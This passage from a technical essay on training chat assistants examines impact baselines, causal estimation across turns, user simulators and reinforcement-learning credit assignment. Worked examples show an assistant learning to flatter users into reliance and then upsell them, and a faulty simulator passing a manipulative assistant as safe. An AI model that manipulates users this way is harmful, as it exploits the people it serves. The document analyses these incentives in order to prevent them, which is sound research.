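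The third is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalised for each change only once, so it has no reason to undo it. All the penalties that used this baseline did well in both environments, and Krakovna and colleagues favoured it.

Two years later, Krakovna changed her position. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted as Vika (2020), she gave the example of a car that has to drive along a straight road with a pedestrian crossing. Once the car has accelerated, doing nothing means running a red light and hitting the pedestrian. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for this predicted harm when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. The collision is then the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to brake.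 The initial inaction baseline compares the collision with a world in which the car never set off, so the agent still has a reason to stop.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends the initial baseline. To prevent offsetting, they suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear end point, and that an agent which keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because it never penalises the same action twice and never penalises inaction.

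The per-turn baseline for an assistant has the same flaw as the stepwise baseline. After eight useful answers, the assistant treats the user's high reliance as given, just as the agent treats the collision as given once the car has accelerated.

The comparison is less close for the session baseline. An agent with an initial inaction penalty has a reason to undo damage, because the penalty continues until the world matches the baseline again. A path-specific objective has no such penalty, so the assistant gains nothing by reducing the user's reliance, and in the nine-turn example it leaves her reliance at 6.5. For the same reason, it has no incentive to undo a good effect on her delicate state. Offsetting, the main objection to the initial baseline in this literature, therefore doesn't apply to path-specific objectives, though the session baseline's other drawbacks remain.

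### Baselines that include outside events

A developer can reduce those drawbacks by including outside events in the imagined conversation. The reference policy writes every answer from the first message on, but whatever happens to the real user independently of the assistant also happens to the imagined user.

Suppose that in the nine-turn example, the reference policy's answers leave z unchanged. Three useful answers have raised the user's reliance from 2 to 3.5. Then, just before turn 4, her employer tells all staff to use the assistant for their spreadsheets, which raises her reliance by either 4 or 3 points.

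| | Announcement adds 4 | Announcement adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual reliance at turn 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Imagined user's reliance at turn 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Total reward, per-turn baseline | 21 (upsells from turn 4) | 21 (upsells from turn 4) |
| Total reward, session baseline held at 2 | 9 (never upsells) | 9 (never upsells) |
| Total reward, session baseline with outside events | 21 (upsells from turn 4) | 9 (never upsells) |

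In the first case, the upsell would have worked with the announcement alone. In the second, the upsell works only because the assistant had already added 1.5 points. Of the three baselines, only the one with outside events distinguishes the two cases. The unnecessary plan is a bad deal for the user in both, and a developer who wants to prevent the sale needs a better reward.

The imagined user has to experience the same events as the real one, not an average of what might have happened. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should avoid breaking the vase itself in the others, so its baseline has to depend on which case it is in. Similarly, if one user in ten receives the announcement worth 4 points, averaging gives every user a baseline of 2.4, which is far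 too low for those who received it and slightly too high for the rest.

In a simulator, the developer can use the same random seed for both conversations, so that the same chance events occur in each. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside simulations. With a real user, the developer usually learns about outside events from her messages, which the assistant has influenced. "My boss wants everything done through you now" describes an outside event, but "I've decided to leave the formulas to you" might instead be the result of three turns of flattery by the assistant. If the developer counts statements like the second as outside events, the baseline depends on the assistant's own answers, and the control incentive returns.

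The result also depends on the reference policy. If that policy's answers raised reliance by 0.5 per turn, like the useful answers in the example, the imagined user's reliance would reach 6 at turn 9 even without an announcement, and the assistant would upsell as it does with the per-turn baseline. A session baseline only stops the assistant from profiting from reliance that the reference policy would not have produced.

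Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Krakovna and colleagues use whatever would happen by default, good or bad, while Lindner and colleagues want a safe policy. For an assistant, the default might be a rival chatbot that flatters its users, and that baseline would permit a good deal of upselling. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses a more demanding standard, defining natural preference shifts as those that would occur if the user knew everything and had full control over how their preferences change. This standard would exclude the effects of the rival's flattery, but nobody can observe such a user.

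Other compromises move the start of the baseline. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses limiting the comparison to a window of time, partly because reversing a change made long ago can harm people who have since made decisions based on it. For an assistant, the developer could hold z at its value from three turns earlier. The comparison would stay closer to the real conversation, but the assistant could still benefit from its influence after a delay. In a longer version of the example, the first upsell would move from turn 9 to turn 12.

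Vika suggests restarting the initial baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. An assistant's baseline could restart each time the user finishes a task, such as repairing a formula. The proposal depends on rewards being rare. In the nine-turn example, every useful answer earns a reward, so the baseline would restart at every turn and the upsell at turn 9 would return.

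## Estimating effects when replies respond to earlier turns

The scores in the earlier examples depend on probabilities that a developer would have to estimate from real sessions, such as the chance that a user relies on the assistant after a certain answer. For a single answer, the developer only needs to send users different versions at random. In a longer session, the assistant chooses its second answer after reading the user's reply to the first, and the two obvious ways of handling that reply in the analysis both give wrong results.

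### The reply as cause and as effect

Take the man with savings again, with invented numbers. A coin decides whether the assistant's first answer recommends a stock fund outright (A_1 = 1) or explains his options (A_1 = 0). He objects with probability 0.6 after a recommendation and 0.2 after an explanation. The assistant then either presses the case for the fund (A_2 = 1) or drops the subject (A_2 = 0). It presses with probability 0.8 after an objection and 0.2 otherwise. Y is 1 if he invests in the fund, and

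E[Y] = 0.5 − 0.3 × (he objects) + 0.1 × A_2.

A thousand such sessions would look like this on average:

| First answer | Reply | Second answer | Sessions | Share who invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Objects | Presses | 240 | 0.3 |
| Recommends | Objects | Drops it | 60 | 0.2 |
| Recommends | No objection | Presses | 40 | 0.6 |
| Recommends | No objection | Drops it | 160 | 0.5 |
| Explains | Objects | Presses | 80 | 0.3 |
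| Explains | Objects | Drops it | 20 | 0.2 |
| Explains | No objection | Presses | 80 | 0.6 |
| Explains | No objection | Drops it | 320 | 0.5 |

If the developer ignores the reply and compares the 440 sessions in which the assistant pressed with the 560 in which it did not, the average values of Y are 0.382 and 0.457. Pressing therefore appears to lower Y by 0.075, although it really raises it by 0.1. The bias arises because the assistant presses mostly when someone has objected. Of the men it pressed, 73% were objectors, compared with 14% of those it did not press. To measure the effect of A_2, the developer has to compare men who gave the same reply.

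The same adjustment ruins the estimate for A_1. Among men who gave the same reply and received the same second answer, the share who invest is identical after a recommendation and after an explanation, so the first answer appears to do nothing. But the recommendation turns another 40% of men into objectors, which costs 0.3 each time. With A_2 held fixed, its effect is −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12. (If the assistant responds in its usual way instead, it also presses more often after a recommendation, and the total effect is −0.096.)

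*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this problem intermediate confounding and gives a second reason why ordinary adjustment fails. Holding the reply fixed can create an association between the first answer and the user's hidden traits. Suppose one man in five is wary. Wary men always object, while the rest object half the time after a recommendation and never after an explanation, so the objection rates are still 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose also that wariness lowers Y by 0.3 and the objection itself does not affect Y. The first answer then has no effect on Y when A_2 is fixed. But everyone who objects to an explanation is wary, while only a third of those who object to a recommendation are, so among objectors the recommendation will appear to raise Y by 0.2.

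### The g-formula

Robins published a solution in 1986, now known as the g-formula. It uses the reply to estimate the effect of the second answer, but lets the frequency of each reply depend on the first answer. To compare recommending and pressing with explaining and dropping the subject, the steps are:

1. Among sessions that began with a recommendation, find the share of men who objected: 0.6.
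2. Among sessions with a recommendation followed by pressing, find the average Y separately for men who objected (0.3) and men who did not (0.6).
3. Weight these averages by the shares from the first step: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42.
4. Do the same for an explanation after which the assistant drops the subject: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44.
5. Subtract: 0.42 − 0.44 = −0.02.

The joint effect is −0.02, which is the −0.12 from the first answer plus the 0.1 from the second. Two simpler calculations miss it badly:

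| Method | Recommend, then press | Explain, then drop it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 0.343 | 0.482 | −0.14 |
| Adjusted, using the overall share of objectors (0.4) | 0.48 | 0.38 | +0.10 |
| g-formula | 0.42 | 0.44 | −0.02 |

The second method even gets the sign wrong, though it differs from the g-formula only in using the same share of objectors for both columns. The raw averages would also mislead a developer looking for the most effective sequence. They are highest for explaining and then dropping the subject, but under the g-formula, explaining and then pressing is the best of the four sequences, at 0.54.

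Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, checked the method on an imaginary cohort of 15,000 people. They specified the outcomes under every sequence of treatments, so they knew the true risks. Treatment at both times lowered the risk of the outcome from 66% to 48%. The raw comparison showed the risk rising by 12 percentage points, and ordinary adjustment showed almost no change. The g-formula recovered all four true risks.

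For a session of T turns, in the form that *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) gives for any number of time points, the formula is

E[Y(a_1, …, a_T)] = Σ E[Y | r, a] × P(r_1) × P(r_2 | r_1, a_1) × … × P(r_T | r_1, a_1, …, r_{T−1}, a_{T−1}).

Here r stands for all the user's messages, a for all the assistant's answers, and the sum runs over every possible series of user messages. The edge g-formula is a related formula in which different user variables can depend on different series of answers.

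The result is correct under two main conditions. At each turn, among sessions with the same history, the choice of the next answer must be unrelated to how the session would otherwise turn out. Each answer being compared must also sometimes follow each history that matters. The developer doesn't need to know everything about the user. In the example with wary men, the formula correctly gives 0.44 for both first answers when the assistant drops the subject, even though nobody recorded who was wary.

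With more than a few turns, there are too many possible series of messages to add up. Researchers estimate how each variable depends on what came before it, then simulate many histories step by step. *A Perspective on Individualized Treatment Effects Estimation from Time-series Health Data* (2024) describes this procedure for patients. The *gfoRmula* software can apply it to treatment rules that respond to a patient's condition, which are the medical equivalent of an assistant's policy. Applied to a conversation, the procedure amounts to running a user simulator.

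### Six different effects

"The effect of the conversation" can mean several things, and random assignment settles only some of them. Fresh and Shin distinguish six main effects.

| Effect of | What the comparison changes | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The condition the researcher puts a person in | Conditions are well defined and random, each can occur, and nobody's assignment affects anyone else |
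| Opening message | The assistant's first words, before the user has written anything | The same, for the opening message |
| Policy | The rule that produces all the answers | The same, and the rule stays fixed from one conversation to the next |
| Single message | One answer, after a given history | Given the history, the answer is as good as random; it has a stable meaning; the alternatives also occur after that history |
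| Whole conversation | The complete exchange | The exchange a person has is as good as random |
| Cumulative exposure | How much of something, such as flattery, a session contains | The amount is unrelated to anything else in the session, or in the user, that affects the outcome |

A developer who tests two versions of an assistant on randomly chosen users measures a policy effect. The test can show that one version leaves people more reliant, but not which answers caused this. Each version must stay fixed during the test, because if it learns from its users, earlier conversations affect later ones.

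A path-specific objective scores one answer at a time, so it requires the effect of a single message, which is much harder to estimate, and then the part of that effect that travels along the approved routes. Even A_1 counts as a message within a conversation if the user writes first, because A_1 already responds to R_1.

Fresh and Shin state four results about what goes wrong when a researcher simply compares observed conversations.

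1. Sessions that contain different messages also have different histories, so the comparison mixes the message's effect with the effect of whatever led to it. In the savings example, the apparent −0.075 from pressing is the true 0.1 plus a bias of −0.175.
2. Because messages bundle several features, even a random choice between two messages does not isolate the effect of, say, politeness.
3. People who have different conversations are different people, since they helped to write them.
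4. Adding up a feature over the session does not remove the bundling. If flattering answers also tend to be long, a session with ten of them contains a lot of flattery and a lot of text.

The last result matters for testing whether influence builds up. A correlation between the number of flattering answers and the user's final reliance could arise because the flattery increased reliance, because something that accompanied it did, or because users who invite flattery would have become reliant anyway.

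### Whether the full transcript is enough

In an appendix, Fresh and Shin take their first result further. They argue that bias can remain even among sessions with exactly the same history, because a hidden trait, such as resistance to persuasion, may still be associated with the next message. This is inconsistent with their own definition of a policy, which draws each message from a distribution that depends only on the history. If U is the hidden trait and π the policy, that definition implies

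P(A_t = a | H_t = h, U = u) = π(a | h) for every u.

If the assistant's policy reads only the logged transcript, then conditioning on the full transcript removes the confounding. A user's wariness, for example, can influence the assistant only through what the user has written, so the assistant is equally likely to pressure a wary user and a trusting user whose transcripts are identical. Because a language model picks its words with some randomness, each turn acts as a small randomized experiment.

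The remaining obstacle is practical, because almost no history occurs twice. Even if each message could take only 100 forms, there would be 10 billion possible histories before A_3. If the developer has also turned off the model's randomness, the model always gives the same answer to the same history, so there is no other answer to compare it with.

Hidden confounding returns in several common situations:

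- The assistant reads something that the log omits, such as account details or the user's tone of voice. If it presses people with large balances harder, and wealthy people invest more anyway, pressing will look too effective.
- The log mixes several models. If paying customers get a different model, the style of an answer reveals something about the customer. Recording which model wrote each answer solves this if that model, too, reads only the transcript.
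- Users can ask for a new answer, and the log keeps only the one they accepted. Their tastes then help to choose A_t.
- A person writes or edits some of the answers, using knowledge from outside the transcript.
- The analyst replaces the history with a summary. Fresh and Shin show that the summary has to keep everything that affects both the next message and the outcome. In the savings example, a summary that records the topic but omits the objection brings back the −0.075.

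The last of these is hard to avoid, because without a summary a developer working from logs has too few comparable sessions.

### Randomising the answer at chosen turns

To address this problem, Fresh and Shin suggest randomising messages within the conversation. At a chosen turn, the system checks whether the history qualifies, for instance because the user has just objected. If it does, the system randomly selects which kind of answer to give. The design resembles medical trials that randomise patients again at each stage of treatment.

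The developer no longer needs matching histories to estimate an average effect, because the coin makes the two groups alike in everything that came before. If a coin had decided whether to press in the savings example, 40% of the men in each group would have been objectors. The averages would have been 0.48 with pressing and 0.38 without it, giving the correct effect of 0.1.

The estimate applies only to the kinds of conversation history at which the coin was used. It also includes the effects of the assistant's later replies, so it changes when the later policy changes. Because it is a total effect, dividing it between understanding and reliance requires measuring both, and a recanting witness causes the same problem as before.

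The average effect also depends on how common each situation is. Suppose pressing raises Y by 0.2 after a mild objection and lowers it by 0.1 after a strong one. If the two are equally common, the average effect is +0.05. If training then produces an assistant that provokes strong objections 80% of the time, the average becomes −0.04. A developer who kept using the original estimate would reward an answer that now lowers Y on average. Fresh and Shin recommend reporting effects separately for different types of context, which would reveal this problem.

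They also discuss restricting both sides to a fixed menu of messages, so that the same histories recur. This makes estimation much easier, but people who pick from a menu may not behave as they would in an ordinary chat.

A developer who can't control individual messages can instead use the assigned condition as an instrument, meaning a source of random variation in some feature of the conversation. Suppose random assignment to a friendly assistant makes some conversations friendlier. The developer can then use the change in outcomes to estimate the effect of friendliness on the people whose conversations became friendlier. This requires that the assignment affect outcomes only through friendliness and make nobody's conversation less friendly. The first requirement looks doubtful, because an instruction to be friendly probably changes other features of the conversation too.

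### A study of crisis counselling

Sometimes an experiment would be wrong or impractical, such as when a developer doesn't want to pressure or flatter people at random just to measure the harm. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, faced this problem with Crisis Text Line, where volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. They wanted to know whether the service should give more conversations to counsellors with certain habits, such as writing longer or more positive messages. They studied the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors.

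Counsellors choose their shifts, and the people who text at night differ from those who text in the afternoon. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75% of conversations reached a proper close, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m. A counsellor could therefore have good results just because of the hours she works. But the service assigns conversations at random within a shift, so the researchers compared counsellors only with others working the same shift.

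Counsellors also react to the people they are talking to. They write "you're welcome" after someone thanks them, which does not mean that writing it more often would help. The researchers therefore measured each counsellor's habits in her even-numbered conversations and her results in the odd-numbered ones, so that a grateful texter in one conversation could not affect both measurements.

Several apparent effects then shrank or disappeared. Conversations that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages, against 20.0 for those the texter abandoned, and counsellors with longer conversations seemed to do much better. Most of that advantage vanished when counsellors' habits and results were measured in different conversations, because abandoned conversations are short by definition. The apparent benefit of positive language also came largely from circumstances. Longer messages and echoing the texter's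 words still looked promising for ratings.

The researchers then used counsellors' habits to predict which of two on the same shift would get better ratings. They were right 56.6% of the time, compared with 53.1% when they used past ratings. For proper closure, the prediction was barely better than chance, at 50.8%. Only 29% of conversations received a rating, and the people who rate may differ from those who do not.

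The study measures the effect of choosing one counsellor over another, which is closer to the effect of a policy than to the effect of a message. A counsellor who echoes people's words may also listen better, and the design does not separate the effects of echoing and listening. A developer could use the same method to compare several versions of an assistant, but not to score a particular answer.

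### Replaying a session with the user's messages unchanged

Estimating a single answer's effect in one particular session requires a counterfactual with the same user on the same day but one answer changed. The easiest approximation is to replay the log. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with five language models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using sessions in which a program playing the user revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced one of the model's answers with the word "Acknowledged", kept all the user messages as recorded, and had the model generate its later answers again.

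They applied this to 237 sessions in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, replacing at least one answer improved the final result, so a model's earlier answers can make its final result worse. On tasks graded as right or wrong, every selected session had failed, so a replacement could not make the result worse. The 63.7% therefore does not measure how often an answer does harm in ordinary sessions. Across all 2,973 sessions for which they replaced every earlier answer, the average gain was only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

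Li and colleagues point out that their effects exclude any later adaptation by the user. This suits their question because it isolates the route through the assistant's reading of its own words, but it omits the routes that matter most for a path-specific objective. If a developer replayed the spreadsheet session with an explanation in place of the bare fix, the woman's third message would still be the recorded request to repair the second formula, although she would now have repaired it herself. The explanation would therefore appear to have taught her nothing.

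### Replaying a session with a simulated user

To let the replies change, the developer needs a model of the user. The replay then follows the three steps of any counterfactual calculation:

1. Infer from the transcript what kind of person the user was.
2. Replace the answer.
3. Run the session forward with the same person and the same chance events, letting both sides respond to what is now different.

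The example with wary men shows what the first step adds. A third of the men who object to the recommendation are wary, and only wary men object to an explanation, so a man who objected to the recommendation would have objected to an explanation with probability 1/3. A man who did not object to the recommendation is not wary, so for him the probability is zero. A newly invented user would object to an explanation with probability 0.2 in either case. This is correct on average, since 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, but too low for the first man and too high for the second.

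The inferred person has to stay the same in both branches. If the developer draws a wary man for one branch and a trusting man for the other, their outcomes will differ by 0.3 for reasons unrelated to the answers. These differences cancel out over many sessions, but they add a lot of noise to a single session's score. Even with the person fixed, the score depends on how the simulator relates his reaction to one message to his reaction to the other.

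During training, the baseline estimate can use only what the user wrote before the answer being scored, because using the user's objection to that answer would bring back the incentive to control the user. An auditor examining finished sessions can use the whole transcript.

### Look-ahead bias and errors that grow by turn

Using the whole transcript carelessly causes a different error. Developers often build simulated users by labelling complete conversations, for example "the user ends up frustrated", and training a model to write the user's messages given the label. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controllable User Simulation* that this biases the simulator whenever the assistant's answers affect the label. They call this look-ahead bias, because the simulated user's early messages already contain information about how the conversation will end.

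In their example, a shopping assistant recommends one of two items. The first leads to a purchase 80% of the time and the second 20%. The old assistant recommended each half the time, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase. A developer uses the simulator to test a new assistant that always recommends the first item. Its true success rate is 80%, but the simulated rate is still 50%, because the simulator selects the label "purchase" half the time and then generates user behavior to match.

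This fault would be particularly bad in a study of influence. If the label is the user's reliance at the end of the session, the simulated user would become reliant as often as users did in the old logs, whatever the new assistant wrote. The developer would conclude that no policy affects reliance, and could pass a manipulative assistant as safe.

Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend controlling the simulator with traits the user has before the session, such as impatience. A second model can then update the user's state at each turn, using only what has happened so far. An impatient user may become frustrated with a poor assistant but stay calm with a good one. Both branches of a replay can use the same profile, so this design suits the three steps above.

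When the new assistant differs from the one in the logs, the simulator's errors also compound with each turn. Tennenholtz and colleagues measure the mismatch by the ratio between the true probability of the user's messages and the simulated one. If each turn adds variance of at least η, the variance of this ratio after T turns is at least (1 + η)^T − 1. With η = 0.1, this lower bound is about 0.6 after five turns and 5.7 after 20.

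They tested this on conversations between real people and shopping assistants with different personas, training the simulators on nine personas and testing them on four others. For each simulator, they compared the variance in the total number of words simulated users wrote with the variance among real users, using a ratio where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Simulator | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 or more turns |
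|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the whole conversation | 1.76 | 3.52 | 7.19 |
| State updated at each turn | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| State updated at each turn, and given the assistant's instructions | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

The improvement is large, but the number of words a person writes is a very different outcome from her reliance or beliefs. On a second dataset, of ordinary chatbot conversations, updating the state at each turn brought the average length of simulated conversations close to that of real ones (4.78 turns against 4.31). Yet simulated users refined their requests step by step in only 30.2% of conversations, compared with 48.4% for real users. The figure was 28.7% for the simulator that used a summary of the whole conversation, so updating the state at each turn hardly helped on this measure.

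Even a small error in simulating the user's state can hide the behavior a developer is looking for. In the earlier nine-turn example with the per-turn baseline, if the simulator raised reliance by 0.4 instead of 0.5 after each useful answer, the first upsell would move from turn 9 to turn 11 and would not appear in a nine-turn simulation.

### How closely simulated users match people

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users against data from real people. Participants discussed a claim with GPT-5, which tried to change their minds, and rated their agreement after each of its messages. The researchers then built a simulated user around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs whose probabilities change as arguments arrive. They compared it with a plain language model playing the user,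 and with a language model given a description of the network in its instructions.

For the replay, Moore and colleagues gave each simulated user the starting beliefs of a real participant, ran the conversation three times, and measured how far the final beliefs and the changes in belief were from those of real people who had started in a similar position. The average error was 0.1429 for the Bayesian network, 0.1450 for the language model with the description, and 0.1454 for the plain language model. Comparing people with one another gave 0.1507. The four figures are close, and all concern a single claim, that social media are making people stupid. Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot.

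They call this counterfactual replay, but it starts each conversation from the beginning instead of changing one answer in the middle. It can show that a simulated user reaches roughly the right end state, but not that the simulated user would react correctly to a different message.

Another of their tests suggests that this distinction matters. In it, a naive persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. This repetition shifted the beliefs of both language-model simulators more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, it moved the plain language model's agreement with internet censorship from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 barely changed it. Among six persuaders, the naive one ranked second with the plain language model, first with the model that had the description, and last with the Bayesian network.

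The three simulators thus had almost the same replay error but disagreed about which messages work. An assistant trained against one of the language models, unlike one trained against the network, might learn to repeat itself. The network's advantage is partly built in, because it weights each argument by how much logic, emotion or authority it contains, and a bare assertion contains little of any. Moore and colleagues did not test the naive persuader on people, so its true rank is unknown.

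Neither simulation study checked whether a simulator predicts how real users respond to two different answers at the same point in a conversation, and the score for a single answer depends on that comparison. To test this, a developer could randomly assign one of two harmless answers at chosen turns to a few hundred users with similar conversation histories, then measure their understanding and reliance. The developer could then check whether the simulator reproduces the differences before using it to score other answers.

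## Training the assistant on the objective

A developer with a simulated user or logged sessions can start training the assistant, usually by reinforcement learning. The assistant holds many conversations, each conversation receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers that lead to higher rewards more likely. The program also has to estimate how much each answer contributed to the conversation's reward, which is called credit assignment.

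A common rule credits an answer with its own reward and all later rewards, shrinking them by a factor γ (the discount) for each turn of delay:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

This makes sense when an explanation at turn 1 lets the user finish her spreadsheet at turn 4, but it also credits flattery at turn 1 that makes her accept an offer at turn 4.

In the earlier nine-turn example, a useful answer earns 1, flattery earns 0.6, and an upsell earns 3 once the user's reliance has reached 6. With γ = 0.8, the first reply gets a credit of 8.7 if the assistant flatters twice and then upsells seven times, and 4.3 if it gives nine useful answers. Training therefore makes the opening flattery more likely, although a useful answer would have earned more on that turn. A lower γ weakens this effect, but at some point in the session flattery still gets more credit than a useful answer unless γ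 is below about 0.17.

### Two recent methods

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) trains the assistant on logged conversations, without a simulated user. In each round of the method, IterPO, the developer deploys the assistant, logs a batch of conversations and computes G_t for every answer. A second model, the value function Q, then learns to predict G_t from the history and the answer. The assistant drafts several answers to each logged history, Q scores them, and training favours the drafts with higher scores. The developer deploys the new version in the next round. The paper proves that if the new policy scores at least as well as the old one under an exact Q at every history, it also does at least as well over whole conversations.

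In tests on six negotiation games, with four rounds of 400 conversations each, IterPO achieved the highest return in five. In two of the games, the trained model revealed its own priorities less often and made more use of what its partner had said, though nobody had rewarded either habit. These are ordinary negotiating skills, but if the reward were sales of a paid plan, Q would give high scores to whatever had preceded sales in the logs, including answers that made users reliant on the assistant.

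Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, use a simulated user instead. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on human conversations and on people's reports of why they wrote their messages. They froze this simulator and had an eight-billion-parameter agent practise with it in sessions of up to 16 turns. They trained the agent with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), running eight conversations for each task and giving credit for doing better than the group's average. Each answer's credit comes from the rule above with γ = 0.8, following Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*. With nine unfamiliar simulated users, the agent scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for an agent that had practised with GPT-5.5.

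In PersuadeGym, one of the training tasks, the agent tries to talk the user out of a position. The simulated user reports a new stance after each message, and the agent's success depends on the change in stance. The reward directly measures the user's stance, which is a delicate state.

This incentive did not reliably make the agents more persuasive, at least with a small model and 100 training steps. Eight of the nine test users gave valid results on PersuadeGym. Compared with the untrained model, the agent that practised with GPT-5.5 had a lower persuasion score with all eight. The agent that practised with the MIMESIS simulator scored higher with four, lower with three and the same with one.

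### Leaving the user's messages out of the loss

In MIMESIS, the agent reads the user's messages, but training excludes them from the loss, the quantity that it tries to make small. Without the refinements that GRPO adds, the loss is

loss = −Σ_t G_t × log π(A_t | H_t),

where π(A_t | H_t) is the probability that the assistant gives answer A_t after history H_t. The sum has a term for each answer and none for the user's messages. This is sensible, because the assistant did not write them, and including them would train it to write like a user.

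It does not remove the incentive to influence what she writes, because her messages still affect G_t. Suppose flattery leads her to write "I could never do this without you", and an upsell then earns a reward of 3. That 3 counts toward the credit for the flattering answer, so training makes the flattery more likely. Freezing the simulator doesn't help either, because it only fixes how the user reacts to each message. The assistant can still choose messages that produce the reactions it needs.

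Comparing the result with a counterfactual is not enough either. *Look Back* (2026) trains a model to predict the return that a different action would have earned, then subtracts this prediction from the actual return to separate the action's effect from luck. The method is unbiased if the predictions are exact, and otherwise its bias is bounded by the model's error. It could keep an assistant from being rewarded for an announcement by the user's employer. But the difference it measures is the answer's total effect, including the part that comes through reliance.

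### The path-specific procedure

To credit only the approved part, the program has to run a session that combines the real answer with the delicate state from a baseline conversation. This is easiest with a simulated user whose task state S and delicate state Z the program can read and overwrite. For a session of T turns, the steps are:

1. **Roll out the session.** The current assistant talks to the simulated user, and the program saves S_t and Z_t at every turn.
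2. **Generate the baseline.** For each turn t, the reference policy takes over from the saved state, before A_t, and finishes the session. The program does this K times. With a session baseline, it runs the reference policy K times from the first message instead.
3. **Impute the delicate state.** The program records how Z develops in each baseline run. These values, z̄, will replace the user's own.
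4. **Recompute the reward.** The program goes back to turn t, sends the user the real answer A_t and lets the current assistant finish the session. At every later turn it overwrites Z with z̄, while the user's understanding and replies develop as usual. It adds up the discounted rewards and averages them over the K runs.
5. **Assign credit by turn.** A_t receives this average and nothing else. The program compares it with the scores of other possible answers to the same history.
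6. **Update.** Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. The program then discards the scores, because they assumed that the old policy would write the later answers.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong because standard GRPO gives every answer in a session the same credit. With a per-turn baseline, shared credit would restore the reward for building reliance. Qian and colleagues found that how they scored the whole session affected performance more than how they divided credit between turns. A developer who looks only at performance might therefore see little reason to keep the credit separate.

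### The cost in extra rollouts

With a per-turn baseline, the full procedure needs K baseline rollouts and K scored rollouts for each of the T answers, which adds 2KT rollouts per session. Most of these are shorter than a full session because they start partway through. A session baseline needs only K baseline rollouts for all turns combined, which reduces the total to K(T + 1).

| Procedure | Extra rollouts | Extra answers to generate | Answers for T = 9, K = 4 |
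|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn policy baseline | 2KT | KT² | 324 |
| Session policy baseline | K(T + 1) | KT(T + 1)/2 | 180 |
| Fixed state, one scored run per turn | T | T(T − 1)/2 | 36 |

The ordinary session has nine answers, so even the option that needs the least computation multiplies the work by five. At the scale of MIMESIS, each training step uses 512 conversations, or up to 8,192 answers. With K = 4 and 16 turns, a per-turn policy baseline would add at most about 524,000 answers to each step.

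In the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, path-specific training added less than 15% to the running time. But the users' tastes were a table of numbers, which a program can replace with very little computation. The researchers also changed only the scores used to select recommenders. Every 10 steps, the program copied the best recommenders over the worst, but each recommender still learned to predict clicks in the ordinary way.

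A developer can reduce the computation in several ways. Conversations in the same GRPO group start from the same message, so they can share a session baseline if the simulated user also starts in the same state. The program could score one randomly chosen answer per session, which gives a noisier estimate but requires only 2K extra rollouts with a per-turn baseline. It could also train IterPO's value function to predict path-specific scores, so that new drafts would need no rollouts until the next round. The training scores would have to come from a simulator, because logs of real users contain no sessions in which the user's reliance stayed at its baseline value.

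### Single-turn training

The simplest alternative is to train each answer on its immediate reward, which means setting γ to 0. In the nine-turn example, the assistant then gives eight useful answers and upsells at turn 9, just as it does with a per-turn baseline that holds reliance at its current value. Training ignores every later reply, so it doesn't reward the assistant for building up reliance. But by turn 9, the first eight answers have already changed the user who supplies the reward. If the developer trains on logged ratings, the assistant will learn what pleases a reliant user from the ratings given late in a session.

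Influence that works immediately is also still rewarded. *ToMAP* (2025), a method for training persuaders, splits each conversation into single turns because optimising over several rounds directly proved hard. Each message earns a reward for the shift in the listener's agreement that follows it, so the persuader has a strong incentive to sway her immediately but none to prepare her for a later argument.

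Single-turn training also loses benefits that take time to appear. If the woman with the spreadsheet prefers a quick fix, single-turn training favours it, even if an explanation would have let her repair the next formula herself. The path-specific objective still credits the explanation, because that benefit comes through her understanding.

The IterPO experiments show how much this can reduce performance. They include a version with γ = 0, and the table gives the average discounted return on scenarios the models had not seen in training.

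| Game | Before training | Single-turn training | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist (selling an item) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum (splitting money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal (dividing items) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Alliance (project issues) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Single-turn training achieved nearly all of IterPO's improvement when the only issue was price, but about a third in Deal or No Deal and Job Interview. Those games reward finding out what the other side values before making an offer, which a good assistant also has to do.

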